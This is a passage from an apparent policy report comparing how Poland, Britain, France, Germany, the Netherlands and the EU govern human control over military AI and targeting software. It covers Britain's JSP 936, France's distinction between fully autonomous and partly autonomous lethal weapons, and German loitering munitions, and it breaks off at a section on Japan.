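Allies differ on whether to adopt Maven for their own forces. Germany and France have declined, citing their reliance on a US company. Poland has signed a contract for it, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026) puts the value at $300 million. Poland was also missing from the A Coruña list and abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2025. The purchase does not necessarily mean that Poland shares Washington's view of safeguards. Because it borders Russia, Poland has strong reasons to want proven software quickly and to keep its forces close to the American ones that might defend it.

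The two sides disagree less about speed than about whether an ally can use American technology without adopting American policy. Forces can exchange data in a common format and still apply different rules about who approves a strike. An ally can therefore keep pace without copying the Pentagon's thresholds, provided it can see and change the thresholds in its software. Mosley's assurance that customers have full operational control suggests that allies can do this, but NATO has not said publicly how much of Maven's configuration it has examined.

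ECFR accepts that NATO needs common command systems, a shared cloud and a standard way to connect drones. It wants every participating government to be able to read the source code. It also wants an independent multinational body to certify and distribute the code, much as the Linux Foundation looks after an operating system that many rival companies use. If Washington refuses, ECFR thinks the EU should build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, despite the high cost. Under either arrangement, Ally A could at least find the 85 per cent threshold in the code and attach its own condition to its drone's video. Ally A would still have to persuade Ally B to honour that condition when a launcher was about to fire.

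## The United Kingdom

Britain is probably the ally closest to Washington in military practice. Its nuclear deterrent depends on agreements with the United States from 1958 and 1963, and in September 2026 its Ministry of Defence began work on an AI partnership with the Pentagon. Yet Britain's written rules on human control are in some respects stricter than American rules. The ministry wrote them before Trump returned to office, and since then it has mostly talked about speed.

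### The British formula

The Ministry of Defence published a Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, together with a policy paper called "Ambitious, safe, responsible". A civilian government team helped it draw up the paper's ethical principles, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The five principles require the ministry to assess how a system affects people, establish who is responsible for it, make sure the relevant staff understand it, reduce bias and unintended harm, and show that it is reliable. The principles overlap heavily with the six NATO had adopted eight months earlier.

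The policy aims for "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Suitable involvement might be a commander choosing the search area for an underwater drone hunting mines, or an officer examining each target for a strike near a town. The Cove, a professional-development website for the Australian Army, compares the policy's formula with those of other allies.

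The British formula is stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could meet the Pentagon's standard by exercising judgment when launching a weapon, even with no way to call it back, while the British formula requires human involvement to amount to control. But the ministry decides what each context requires, and the formula sets no minimum. Britain uses the campaigners' phrase at home but has not committed to their treaty, and it did not join the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025.

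### What a project has to do

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into internal orders, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, whose public part is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Staff have to follow any instruction that uses "must", although the document is not a law, while "should" marks recommended practice. It applies to weapons and, unlike Directive 3000.09, to decision-support software, including programs that recognise objects in surveillance images or propose courses of action.

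Suppose the British Army wants software that searches drone video and ranks possible targets for an officer. The project would go roughly like this:

1. The team identifies its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer and carries out an ethical risk assessment at the outset. It has to consider everyone the software could affect, including civilians and the people the army wants to attack.
2. It rates the risk by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who can approve the project. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to a committee that covers all of defence. The army can approve moderate and minor ones itself.
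3. For every setting in which officers would use the software, the team sets out where people are involved and who is accountable. It also analyses which tasks belong to people and which to the machine.
4. It defines the conditions the software is meant for, sets performance targets and demonstrates that the software meets them. The worse a failure would be, the more confidence it needs.
5. If the software comes from abroad, the senior officer must be satisfied, personally or through delegates, that it meets British policy.
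6. The team keeps managing the risks once the software is in use. If the software starts behaving outside acceptable bounds, the army must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

Every year, the board of each major organisation must also send the second permanent under-secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

That procedure is more demanding than what most governments have published, but it leaves the ministry a lot of discretion. The level of approval a system needs depends on its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A dangerous system with convincing safeguards on paper might therefore need only the army's own approval. AI in "kinetic effects", roughly anything that physically strikes a target, merits special attention, but it is unclear whether this includes software that only recommends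 a strike. Teams can also adapt requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state".

The ministry has no list of forbidden systems either. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks this much less likely than finding an acceptable way to build them.

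The directive also sets no minimum time for an officer to examine a target. For software that advises an operator, it states that teams should identify other sources for the same information and where those sources came from. This is the provision most relevant to a mistake like the strike on the school at Minab, where a second, more recent source might have shown that the building was a school. Because the directive uses the word "should", a team can skip this step without breaking a rule.

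### Money for speed

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set the direction for spending, and the UK Government announced that the Ministry of Defence would move to spending at least 10 per cent of its budget on drones and other novel technologies. The review also called for a Digital Targeting Web, a network connecting what the ministry calls "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", so that the best-placed ship, aircraft or battery can fire once someone has approved a strike.

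The army is already using an early part of this network, Project ASGARD, with its troops in Estonia. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that hundreds of soldiers took part in a May 2026 exercise that used the targeting web. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a £900 million purchasing framework has put 26 suppliers under contract to provide ASGARD with AI decision support.

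The government committed most of the money on 30 June 2026, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The plan allocates over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, or $6.6 billion by Army Technology's (2026) conversion. Ministers called this Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare, but it is under 2 per cent of the £298 billion the ministry will spend in those years, although other programmes also contain AI.

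Much of the £5 billion has little to do with the argument over killer robots. The two largest items are at least £1.3 billion for a fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels and £1.1 billion for autonomous mine hunting. Other items are more relevant to that argument, such as £220 million for up to 24 armed drones to fly alongside Apache helicopters and £300 million to start developing uncrewed fighter jets. The ministry calls both kinds of aircraft autonomous but does not say whether they could select and engage targets by themselves. It separately budgets £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web and £370 million for ASGARD.

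The plan's reasoning is often close to the Pentagon's. The passage on autonomy states that "speed is decisive", and the chapter on AI repeats the review's claim that whoever gets new technology to the troops fastest will win. A new unit, Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), has £100 million and reports directly to the head of the armed forces. It will work in sprints of six to nine months, and one of its four tasks is to develop swarms of AI-enabled drones. The British formula will be hard to apply to swarms, because one operator cannot follow dozens of drones individually. Control would have to come mainly from limits people set before launch.

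The taskforce also has "permissions and operating freedoms" meant to let it deliver as fast as the technology develops. The plan does not list them. They may cover only procurement and staffing, but if they also shorten the checks in JSP 936, the ministry will have changed its rules in practice without rewriting them.

In a Washington speech in October, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, set out a target of cutting the time from concept to contract for new equipment from six years to two. According to *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026), he cited a missile system that industry had designed and delivered in four months from a two-sentence requirement.

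### Partners in Kyiv and Washington

On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI agreement with President Zelenskyy in Kyiv. It makes Britain the first foreign country with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI. The UK Government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, describes a database of millions of objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed drones, recorded by thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors on the battlefield.

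Developers can use such images to train software to recognise the same objects in new footage. Real footage is valuable because it shows vehicles as they look in war, half hidden, damaged or blurred by a bad camera. But software trained to find Russian armour in Ukrainian fields may do worse in Arctic snow or a crowded Gulf port. JSP 936 warns that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside the conditions for which it was designed. Its rule on foreign AI also covers foreign data, so British officials have to check the Ukrainian material before the forces rely on it.

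The first pilot projects are modest. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that can protect military bases from intruders, including protesters, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots.

Burnham announced the American partnership four weeks later, on 22 September, while visiting New York for the UN General Assembly. Taskforce RAID will work with Cameron Stanley's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office at the Pentagon. According to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), they will speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and help protect sea lanes, airspace and other critical infrastructure. The announcement described "the launch of work" on a partnership, so the two countries may not field anything under it for some time.

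In a March declaration, the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on common data standards for counter-drone systems (Scher, 2026, *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*). With these standards, a British radar could pass a track to an American weapon without a custom-built connection. Each country could still decide who has to approve the shot.

In the same week, Burnham used his first UN speech to promote global AI rules through the G20, which Britain will host in 2027. *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump rejects such rules. The British government apparently sees no contradiction in arguing for international rules on AI in general while building military AI with the US government, which opposes such rules.

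### What the newer documents leave out

Human control is central to JSP 936, but the main passages on AI in the documents that followed do not mention it. None of these texts warns that AI could start or widen a war.

| Document | Human control | Escalation | Safeguards mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, November 2024 (chapters on law, ethics, governance and human–AI teams) | "Meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement | Absent | Risk ratings, testing, approval, withdrawal of faulty systems |
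| Defence Investment Plan, June 2026 (chapters on AI and the targeting web, passage on autonomy) | Absent | Absent | Promise of new policies on dependable AI and responsible use |
| UK–Ukraine declaration, August 2026 | Absent | Absent | Joint assurance, "proportionate governance", protection of data and intellectual property |
| UK–US partnership announcement, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | "Trusted" capabilities, a general reference to responsible use |

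The directive applies to British projects whether or not a press release mentions it. Two of the documents are also very short. The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine is about a page long and creates no legal obligations, but it commits both countries to the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" use of military AI. Its specific safeguards cover data, intellectual property and exports, but none protect people whom the resulting systems might strike by mistake.

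The investment plan is harder to excuse because it is long and has a whole chapter on AI. In it, the ministry presents the targeting web as a way to gain "choice and speed" in deciding how to destroy a target. The plan does not discuss how officers would keep control as decisions got faster, or the risk that an opponent who expects a faster British strike might shoot first.

The closest JSP 936 comes to addressing escalation is a technical instruction to consider how failures might spread between connected systems. Britain has accepted broader warnings in texts it agreed with other governments, most recently at A Coruña in February 2026. In 2025 it voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The ministry seems to treat escalation as a subject for diplomats rather than something project teams have to assess.

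Ministers did not dwell on the risks in Parliament either. The then defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, presented the investment plan to MPs on 30 June, four months after the Iran war began. He described a targeting web "underpinned by the most advanced AI and software", according to the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, and spoke of cutting the time from decision to strike. The plan's main lessons from the war concern air and missile defence, readiness and the value of connecting weapons and data. There is little public evidence that ministers have told Parliament how British officers should check targets proposed by software in light of what happened at Minab.

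### Testing, secrecy and the "kill switch"

Three weeks after Burnham's visit to New York, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that rapid investment in military AI could make Britain less safe unless the government also requires testing, publishes more about how it uses AI and helps to shape international rules. They do not oppose military AI, and they accept that it has given armies real advantages in Ukraine and Iran.

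They point to a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. They also cite reports that an algorithm picked out the school in Minab, Iran, as a target and that the people overseeing it missed the error. If those reports are right, AI played a larger part in the Minab strike than was known in the first months afterward.

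The ministry can fairly reply that JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory. The disagreement is about whether projects follow the directive when they are in a hurry, which outsiders have little means of finding out. The annual assurance statements go to a civil servant. The ministry has not released the second part of the directive, which contains the method for rating risks, so outsiders cannot work out how it would classify a given system.

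The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. Every major organisation in the ministry had appointed one by then, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Appointing them was a necessary first step, but publishing how many projects they have stopped or sent back would be much more informative, even without the projects' names.

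The other worry is dependence on the United States. Cole and Wilkinson report "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster and say some policymakers fear relying more heavily on an ally they do not trust. A kill switch would let Washington or an American company turn off software during a war. Palantir denies that the software it sells to NATO has one. Withholding updates or new models would take effect more slowly, but it could still leave British forces with software that no longer recognised the enemy's latest equipment.

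Britain has given Palantir a large role. In September 2025 they agreed a partnership to develop AI for planning and targeting, and the company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country, according to the UK Government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Nine months later, a cross-party committee of MPs called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee's most specific demand in the UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) concerned the health service, where it wants the government to use a break clause in 2027. Its argument about being locked in to one supplier applies at least as well to an army, which cannot easily change its targeting software during a war.

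The government wants to build more at home while staying close to Washington. It promises a "UK sovereign Digital Targeting Web" and plans to buy British by default in the sectors it considers most important. CSIS reports that a government directive of March 2026 told departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the Ukrainian agreement as "AI sovereignty in practice". The agreement gives Britain a source of battlefield data that Washington does not control. Tinline (2026) argues in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop advanced military technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

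This may work for new British systems, but it is less useful for the American ones that Britain already uses or will develop with the Pentagon. For those, the main protection is the JSP 936 rule that foreign AI must meet British policy. Officials can apply the rule only if they have enough information about the product, and the directive recognises that security and intellectual property may prevent full access. In that case, it says teams should find another way to understand the system, presumably by testing it heavily from the outside. Teams can measure how often the software makes mistakes this way, but they can't learn what the next American update will change.

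### Rules kept, priorities changed

Britain has kept its rules on military AI. It still uses the phrase "meaningful human control" rather than the weaker American one, and JSP 936 still requires much of what the Pentagon's critics in Congress are trying to write into American law. But the government's priorities have shifted to faster targeting and procurement. It is funding both, and ministers are promoting them in speeches.

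Washington is probably not the main cause of Britain's hurry. The Strategic Defence Review came seven months before Hegseth's acceleration memorandum, and the ministry urged its staff to adopt AI "at pace" in the cover note to JSP 936, when Biden was still president. British ministers mostly justify the hurry by pointing to Ukraine and Russia. American pressure is more visible in the size of the budget. The investment plan describes the United States as "rightly demanding" that Europe do more for its own security.

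Britain has also found it easy to keep its wording because the wording rules out little. The ministry can buy swarms, armed drones and a targeting web under the 2022 formula as long as it judges the human involvement appropriate to the context. It also argues in JSP 936 that good safeguards help commanders trust AI and "move faster", whereas the Pentagon under Hegseth tends to treat safeguards as a source of delay. The British view gives officials a reason to keep safeguards, though perhaps not those that do slow a project down.

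The rules may soon change. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, and the government has promised new policies on dependable AI and its responsible use in the investment plan. If the ministry keeps the requirement for meaningful control and the duty to withdraw faulty systems, it will have changed its priorities without weakening its rules. But if it keeps the wording on meaningful control and lets Taskforce RAID skip the risk assessment, British policy will be much closer to Washington's than that wording suggests.

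## France, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union

Britain has kept its wording on human control while developing new military AI with the Pentagon. France and Germany also have firm wording on human control, but they are warier of American suppliers, and both declined to adopt Maven for their own forces. The Netherlands buys from American companies more readily. All three EU countries are rearming fast, mainly because of Russia, and they settled most of their positions on human control before Washington made speed its policy.

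### The Paris declaration of February 2025

France hosted an international AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. The summit produced a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. Its signatories promised never to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also promised that people would remain responsible for developing, deploying and using military AI.

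*Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, counts 26 signatories to the declaration, most of them European. The number had reached 28 by the time France replied to a UN consultation on military AI later that year (*Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*). Romansky, who spoke at the summit's military session, noted that the declaration set up no concrete governance measures.

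A lot depends on how signatories interpret the word "completely". Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a stretch of road for tanks, and the drone picks one and dives into it. Under the Pentagon's definition this is an autonomous weapon, because nobody intervenes after launch. But the officer chose the road, the type of target and the time of the attack, so a signatory could argue that the drone was never completely outside human control.

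The French politicians Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE2*, described the declaration as a promise by France and about thirty other countries never to use lethal autonomous weapons. That is true only if "autonomous" has the narrow meaning that French officials give it.

The declaration came 11 months before Hegseth's acceleration memorandum, so it cannot be a reply to that policy. The French government did not treat the declaration as a reason to slow down. *Paris AI Action Summit* (Tilenni, 2025) reports that Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister, repeated in a speech during the same summit that France wanted to be Europe's leading power in military AI and one of the top three in the world.

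### What France forbids

In 2024 France told the UN that fully autonomous lethal weapons could not offer any lasting assurance of complying with humanitarian law and that states should prohibit them. The definition behind this position comes from an April 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*. The committee, which advises the defence minister, distinguished between two categories:

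- Lethal autonomous weapons, or SALA in French, can change their own operating rules, including the rules for engaging targets, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military commanders. France rejects them.
- Lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, or SALIA, remain under human control. France may develop and use them within limits.

The ban restricts France little, because few armies would want a weapon that rewrites its own rules of engagement. The drone on the road would probably count as a SALIA if it kept to the area and type of target it was given. French policy therefore also allows much of what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon.

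In July 2026 the Communist MP Lecoq tried to remove this distinction from a parliamentary resolution on autonomous weapons. Lecoq (2026) argued in *Amendement n° AE9* that the distinction could cause confusion and did not appear in the Geneva draft. Nobody defended the amendment in committee, and it lapsed.

In its 2025 reply to the UN, France calls for "appropriate" human control, which depends on human factors such as fatigue and stress, how transparent the system is, and how fast the situation is changing. France says commanders should be able to raise or lower a system's autonomy during an operation, and warns against restricting a system so much that it loses its advantages. The French position is close to the British formula and not far from the American one.

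The same document is stricter about software that advises people, a subject the Paris pledge barely addresses. An operator or commander must be able to judge whether the system's results are correct and discard them if necessary. Lawyers should review a system again when new components could significantly change its effects. Staff should record its errors and the circumstances in which they happened. Such checks might catch a mistake like the one at Minab if the officer had time to carry them out.

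France also wants to remain free to do research. It opposes broad preemptive bans because it needs to understand weapons its enemies might use, even if it would not use them itself.

In a 2025 reply to a UN request sent to all governments, France warned that breakthroughs in detection, attack or decision-making could upset the military balance and lead to escalation, and that competition over AI could become an arms race. It also argued that AI could prevent accidental escalation by catching false alarms. The discussion of escalation begins with the danger of AI "in the wrong hands", so France probably had its adversaries in mind, not the Pentagon.

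### An agency built for speed and independence

The French defence ministry set up an agency for defence AI, AMIAD, in 2024, shortly after publishing a strategy on the subject. According to a hearing of its director at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the strategy has more than €2 billion in funding up to 2030. The chair of the hearing quoted Lecornu as saying that the French army would either make its mark in AI or fall behind.

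The agency's work ranges from office software to combat robots. In September 2025 it gained a supercomputer called Asgard, unrelated to the British army's project of the same name. In December it took charge of a three-year agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*. The company will adapt its models using defence data and run them on French infrastructure, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. A separate internal service for translating and summarising documents already has more than 100,000 users.

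Other French projects are closer to combat. One sorts underwater sounds so that the navy's acoustic analysts can concentrate on the few that matter. Another, Arcadia, is meant to connect sensors, weapons and command systems, much as Maven and Ukraine's Delta do. In June 2025, AMIAD also agreed to work with the aircraft maker Dassault on AI for air combat, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense*.

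Pendragon, a unit of aerial drones and ground robots coordinated by AI, is the project that will test the French rule most directly. The army is due to try it out by 2027. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) describes it as an "autonomous combat unit". That description does not make it a SALA, because robots can move, share information and divide up an area by themselves while a person still approves each shot. But someone will have to decide beforehand whether the unit may keep firing if jamming cuts it off from its operators.

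AMIAD also works under ethical guidance. In January 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee set out principles for military AI in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). One principle limits each system to clearly defined uses for which the armed forces have tested and approved it. They must repeat the checks as the system and its uses change. Repeating them could take a long time for a language model that its developer updates every few months.

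On 19 June 2026, two weeks after Trump signed his memorandum, the new defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". EU law lets governments depart from the usual procurement rules to protect such interests. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes her as saying that purchases could take weeks instead of months where necessary, and that AI now had the same status as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

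The ministry attributed this to rapid changes on the battlefield and the need to be ready for a major war by 2030, rather than to Washington, although the timing suggests a link. France had also been moving in this direction since at least 2024. Like the British investment plan published 11 days later, the announcement is about buying quickly. It says the ministry must control which dependencies it accepts. It does not mention human control over the use of force or the risk of escalation, although it defines defence AI as AI in systems that allow the use of force.

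That summer, the French parliament passed a bill that provided an extra €36 billion for defence and listed AI and robots among its priorities (Sénat, 2026). The bill became law in August as *Loi n° 2026-791* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2026), which also requires the government to complete its next strategic exercise by July 2027, 11 months earlier than planned.

### French politicians disagree about how firm to be

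In July 2026, three French senators warned in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* that France was moving far too slowly and was not ready for a war of robots (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). Ukraine was using almost 15,000 drones a day, while France had a few thousand in total. At the end of 2024, the French forces had only 31 anti-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles.

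The senators argue for more autonomy because jamming blocks nearly all radio links and satellite navigation along parts of the Ukrainian front, where a drone that needs constant instructions from its pilot is of little use. They acknowledge that France has historically opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but point out that some of its allies and competitors are still researching greater automation. They write in one heading of their report that global competition requires an update of French doctrine. They do not propose that France drop its ban, but their argument shows how pressure on the ban could grow, partly because of allies' research.

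The senators also discuss the fighting that followed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. They conclude that cheap drones can exhaust an advanced air defence because each interceptor costs so much more than its target. Their overview does not address the controversy over AI-assisted targeting in that war.

Members of the lower house were more worried about control. On 15 July its foreign affairs committee debated a resolution in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026). Politicians from the far left to the far right agreed that a machine should not decide on its own to kill. Vincent Ledoux, from President Macron's party, was concerned that an ambitious treaty might bind only the states that already agreed with it. In an earlier debate, other groups had warned that strict rules could hold back European defence companies.

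Pierre Pribetich, the Socialist MP who presented the resolution, gave the clearest warning about escalation in these French texts from 2026. He argued that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to use force, because fewer of their own soldiers would die, and could contribute to an arms race. Socialist MPs had tabled the resolution in May, after the Iran war began, but Pribetich's main example was Ukraine. A resolution by MPs does not commit the government.

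Aurélien Saintoul, who had written the amendment about the Paris declaration, agreed that a person should be part of the decision but said this was not enough, because human approval can mean little in practice. He cited an Israeli researcher's article on the target-selection programs used by Israel's army. None of this is an official French reaction to American targeting in Iran.

### Germany and the jammed drone

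The German position sounds much like the French one. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely removed from human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. In August 2025 Germany, France, the Netherlands and eight other European states submitted a joint paper in Geneva on the human role in using autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The paper therefore leaves room for a person to exercise control before launch.

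In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders of loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark, for roughly €270 million each. Helsing's model, the HX-2, is a drone that weighs about 12 kilograms and has a range of up to 100 kilometres.

Helsing promotes the HX-2 as able to search for targets, recognise them again and attack them even without a continuous data link. It also promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. A person in the loop has to approve an attack before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. Pribetich simply called the HX-2 an autonomous drone. Whether he or the company is right depends on when the link fails:

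1. The operator sees a rocket launcher on the screen, marks it and orders an attack. Jamming then cuts the link. The software recognises the same launcher in its camera image and steers the drone into it. A person chose this target, and the software did the work of a very good guidance system.
2. Jamming cuts the link before the drone has found anything. The software searches the area, identifies a vehicle as a launcher and attacks. A person chose the area and the kind of target, but nobody chose this vehicle, and nobody could call off the attack.

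The first case is consistent with almost any promise of human control. The second meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and its operator is hard to describe as on the loop, since watching and intervening require a link. Germany could still defend it, because a weapon confined to an area and a target type is not *completely* removed from human control. The outcome depends on settings and rules of engagement, which armies seldom publish.

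The German government will always say it supports human control, so it is more useful to ask whether its forces may use the HX-2 drone against targets that an operator has not already marked. The government could rule this out, but that would make the weapon much less useful on a front like Ukraine's, where jamming may begin well before a drone reaches its target.

Germany has warned about escalation mostly in texts it shares with other governments. It supported the broad warning in the UN resolution of December 2025 and the narrower one at A Coruña. Germany placed its February drone orders after several years of watching Ukraine fight with such drones, which explains the orders better than a Pentagon memorandum that was a few weeks old.

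### The Netherlands at home

The Netherlands has used automatic weapons for longer than its diplomacy might suggest. For decades its navy has used Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made anti-missile gun that can fire by itself while the crew supervises.

In 2015 official advisers to the Dutch government described a "wider loop", in which people exercise meaningful control by choosing the targets, the weapon and the conditions of its use before they launch it. The government broadly accepted the idea. It opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but does not require an operator to approve every shot. How strict this standard is depends on how well the people planning an attack know the area and how tightly they limit the weapon. It requires very little if they assign the weapon a large area and leave it there for a day.

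The Dutch defence ministry's strategy for data science and AI runs from 2023 to 2027, so it also predates the change in Washington. At A Coruña, Brekelmans argued for combining faster development with responsible use, as ThePrint also reported. The Netherlands, which hosted the first REAIM summit, had already been making both arguments for three years.

The Dutch navy began operating the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, in March 2026, and Anduril, also American, won a Dutch contract for anti-drone defences two months later. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) lists both purchases. The V-BAT mostly gathers images. The anti-drone system is more significant, because the Dutch are most likely to want a machine to fire under supervision, as Goalkeeper does, when defending against drones. The Netherlands,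 which has done more than any other country to promote responsible military AI, will then have to decide what limits to set on American software.

### Why the EU's AI law stops at the barracks gate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is among the strictest AI laws in the world, but it excludes military applications, as *International Guidelines for Military AI* notes. The exclusion covers AI that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators justified it mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

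Because of the word "exclusively", the Act can apply to software that armies also use. If a company sells image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act covers only the police's use. If the army later lends its version to the police, the Act covers that use too. It does not cover a targeting program that only the army uses.

As a result, EU law may require a European company to do more thorough documentation and testing for software that screens job applicants than for software that ranks targets. The second reason is less convincing because international law has no specific rules on military AI, and governments in Geneva have not even agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

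In September 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for a common European position, and it warned of an uncontrolled arms race. In January 2021 it again called for a ban on such weapons when they are not under meaningful human control. Its resolutions cannot bind member states on defence, and both are much older than the American memorandum. French MPs were still asking for a common European position in July 2026.

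Parliament had more success in setting conditions on funding. Since 2021, the binding rules of the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, have excluded lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. The exclusion applies only to projects that receive money from the fund, so Germany can still buy loitering munitions from its national budget without meeting this condition. Because the condition concerns attacks on people, a weapon designed to find and hit empty radar stations might be eligible for funding.

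The EU's newer plans are mostly about industry. Its defence white paper of March 2025 promised a technology roadmap that would focus first on AI and quantum technology. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* compares such documents with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on the US armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. It finds that the European ones lack specific recommendations on AI in defence, though it notes a separate white paper from Brussels on trustworthy military AI, which draws on NATO's six principles. Those principles borrow from the Pentagon, so the EU's guidance rests partly on American ideas from 2020.

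### Would European systems follow European rules?

The best argument for European-made systems is that European governments could more easily inspect and change them. Under AMIAD's arrangement with Mistral, for example, if the models run on French computers, the agency can test each new version before officers use it, refuse an update, keep its own records of errors and set the confidence level at which the software proposes a target. An ally using American software has to negotiate for each of these powers. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Bertrand Rondepierre*, Rondepierre, the agency's director, defines sovereignty as "mastering the technologies".

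Europe still relies partly on American technology and investment for its defence. An American company designed the Asgard supercomputer, and another, Nvidia, makes its chips, as RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) points out. American investors supplied more than a third of the nearly $9 billion that European defence technology companies raised in 2025. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, is working with Anduril on drones and missiles for European customers. These ties don't give Washington a say in who approves a strike, but they do mean that systems described as "European-made" are often only partly European.

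The more serious objection is that control over technology is useful for any policy, including one of speed. In June 2026, for example, the ministry classed AI as an essential security interest to protect French independence, which immediately let it skip procedures that had slowed it down. French arms makers also want to go faster. Seven companies, including Thales and Safran, contributed to a 53-page report calling for AI to reach the army sooner, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*. Helsing raised another €1.6 billion in July 2026, and its investors will presumably expect it to sell many drones.

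Separation from the United States could even increase the demand for speed. *A European Way of War Without the United States* (Stewart, 2026) considers how NATO's European members would fight Russia if American help did not arrive. They would have plenty of tanks and aircraft but much less of the surveillance and planning that lets a large force act quickly, so they would take longer to find targets, strike them and check the results. Software that finds targets in the remaining data is an obvious way to make up some of the lost time. A European army without American support might therefore rely more heavily on AI targeting and have less information to check it.

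ICDS's contrast between American speed and European caution still roughly fits the official texts. Vautrin was also talking about buying systems faster, which need not lead to faster strikes. But if a ministry has weeks instead of months to buy a system, testing is one of the few things it can shorten. The value of the French principle that forces must test AI for each defined use will become clear when a promising product fails its tests and the army still wants it.

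Separate European rules would also have a military drawback. The German Marshall Fund worries that conflicting standards on targeting would make it harder for allied systems to work together. It suggests that Europeans and Americans first agree on less contentious uses, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing intelligence. That seems sensible, although processing intelligence is riskier than it sounds, because militaries use intelligence to draw up target lists.

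European governments can set conditions on military AI whether or not they buy it from European suppliers. The Defence Fund already refuses to pay for certain weapons, and a defence ministry could write similar terms into any contract, with Helsing or with Anduril. It could require access to the settings, a record of every target the software proposed, and a clear rule for what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. Governments would have to ask for these terms even from a European supplier, though it is probably more likely to agree because European governments are its main customers.

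## Japan

Japan already imposes conditions like these on the equipment it develops itself. Its Defence Ministry published its first AI policy in 2024 and a review procedure for AI weapons projects in 2025. By late 2026 the government was planning to buy tens of thousands of uncrewed systems.

### The policy of July 2024

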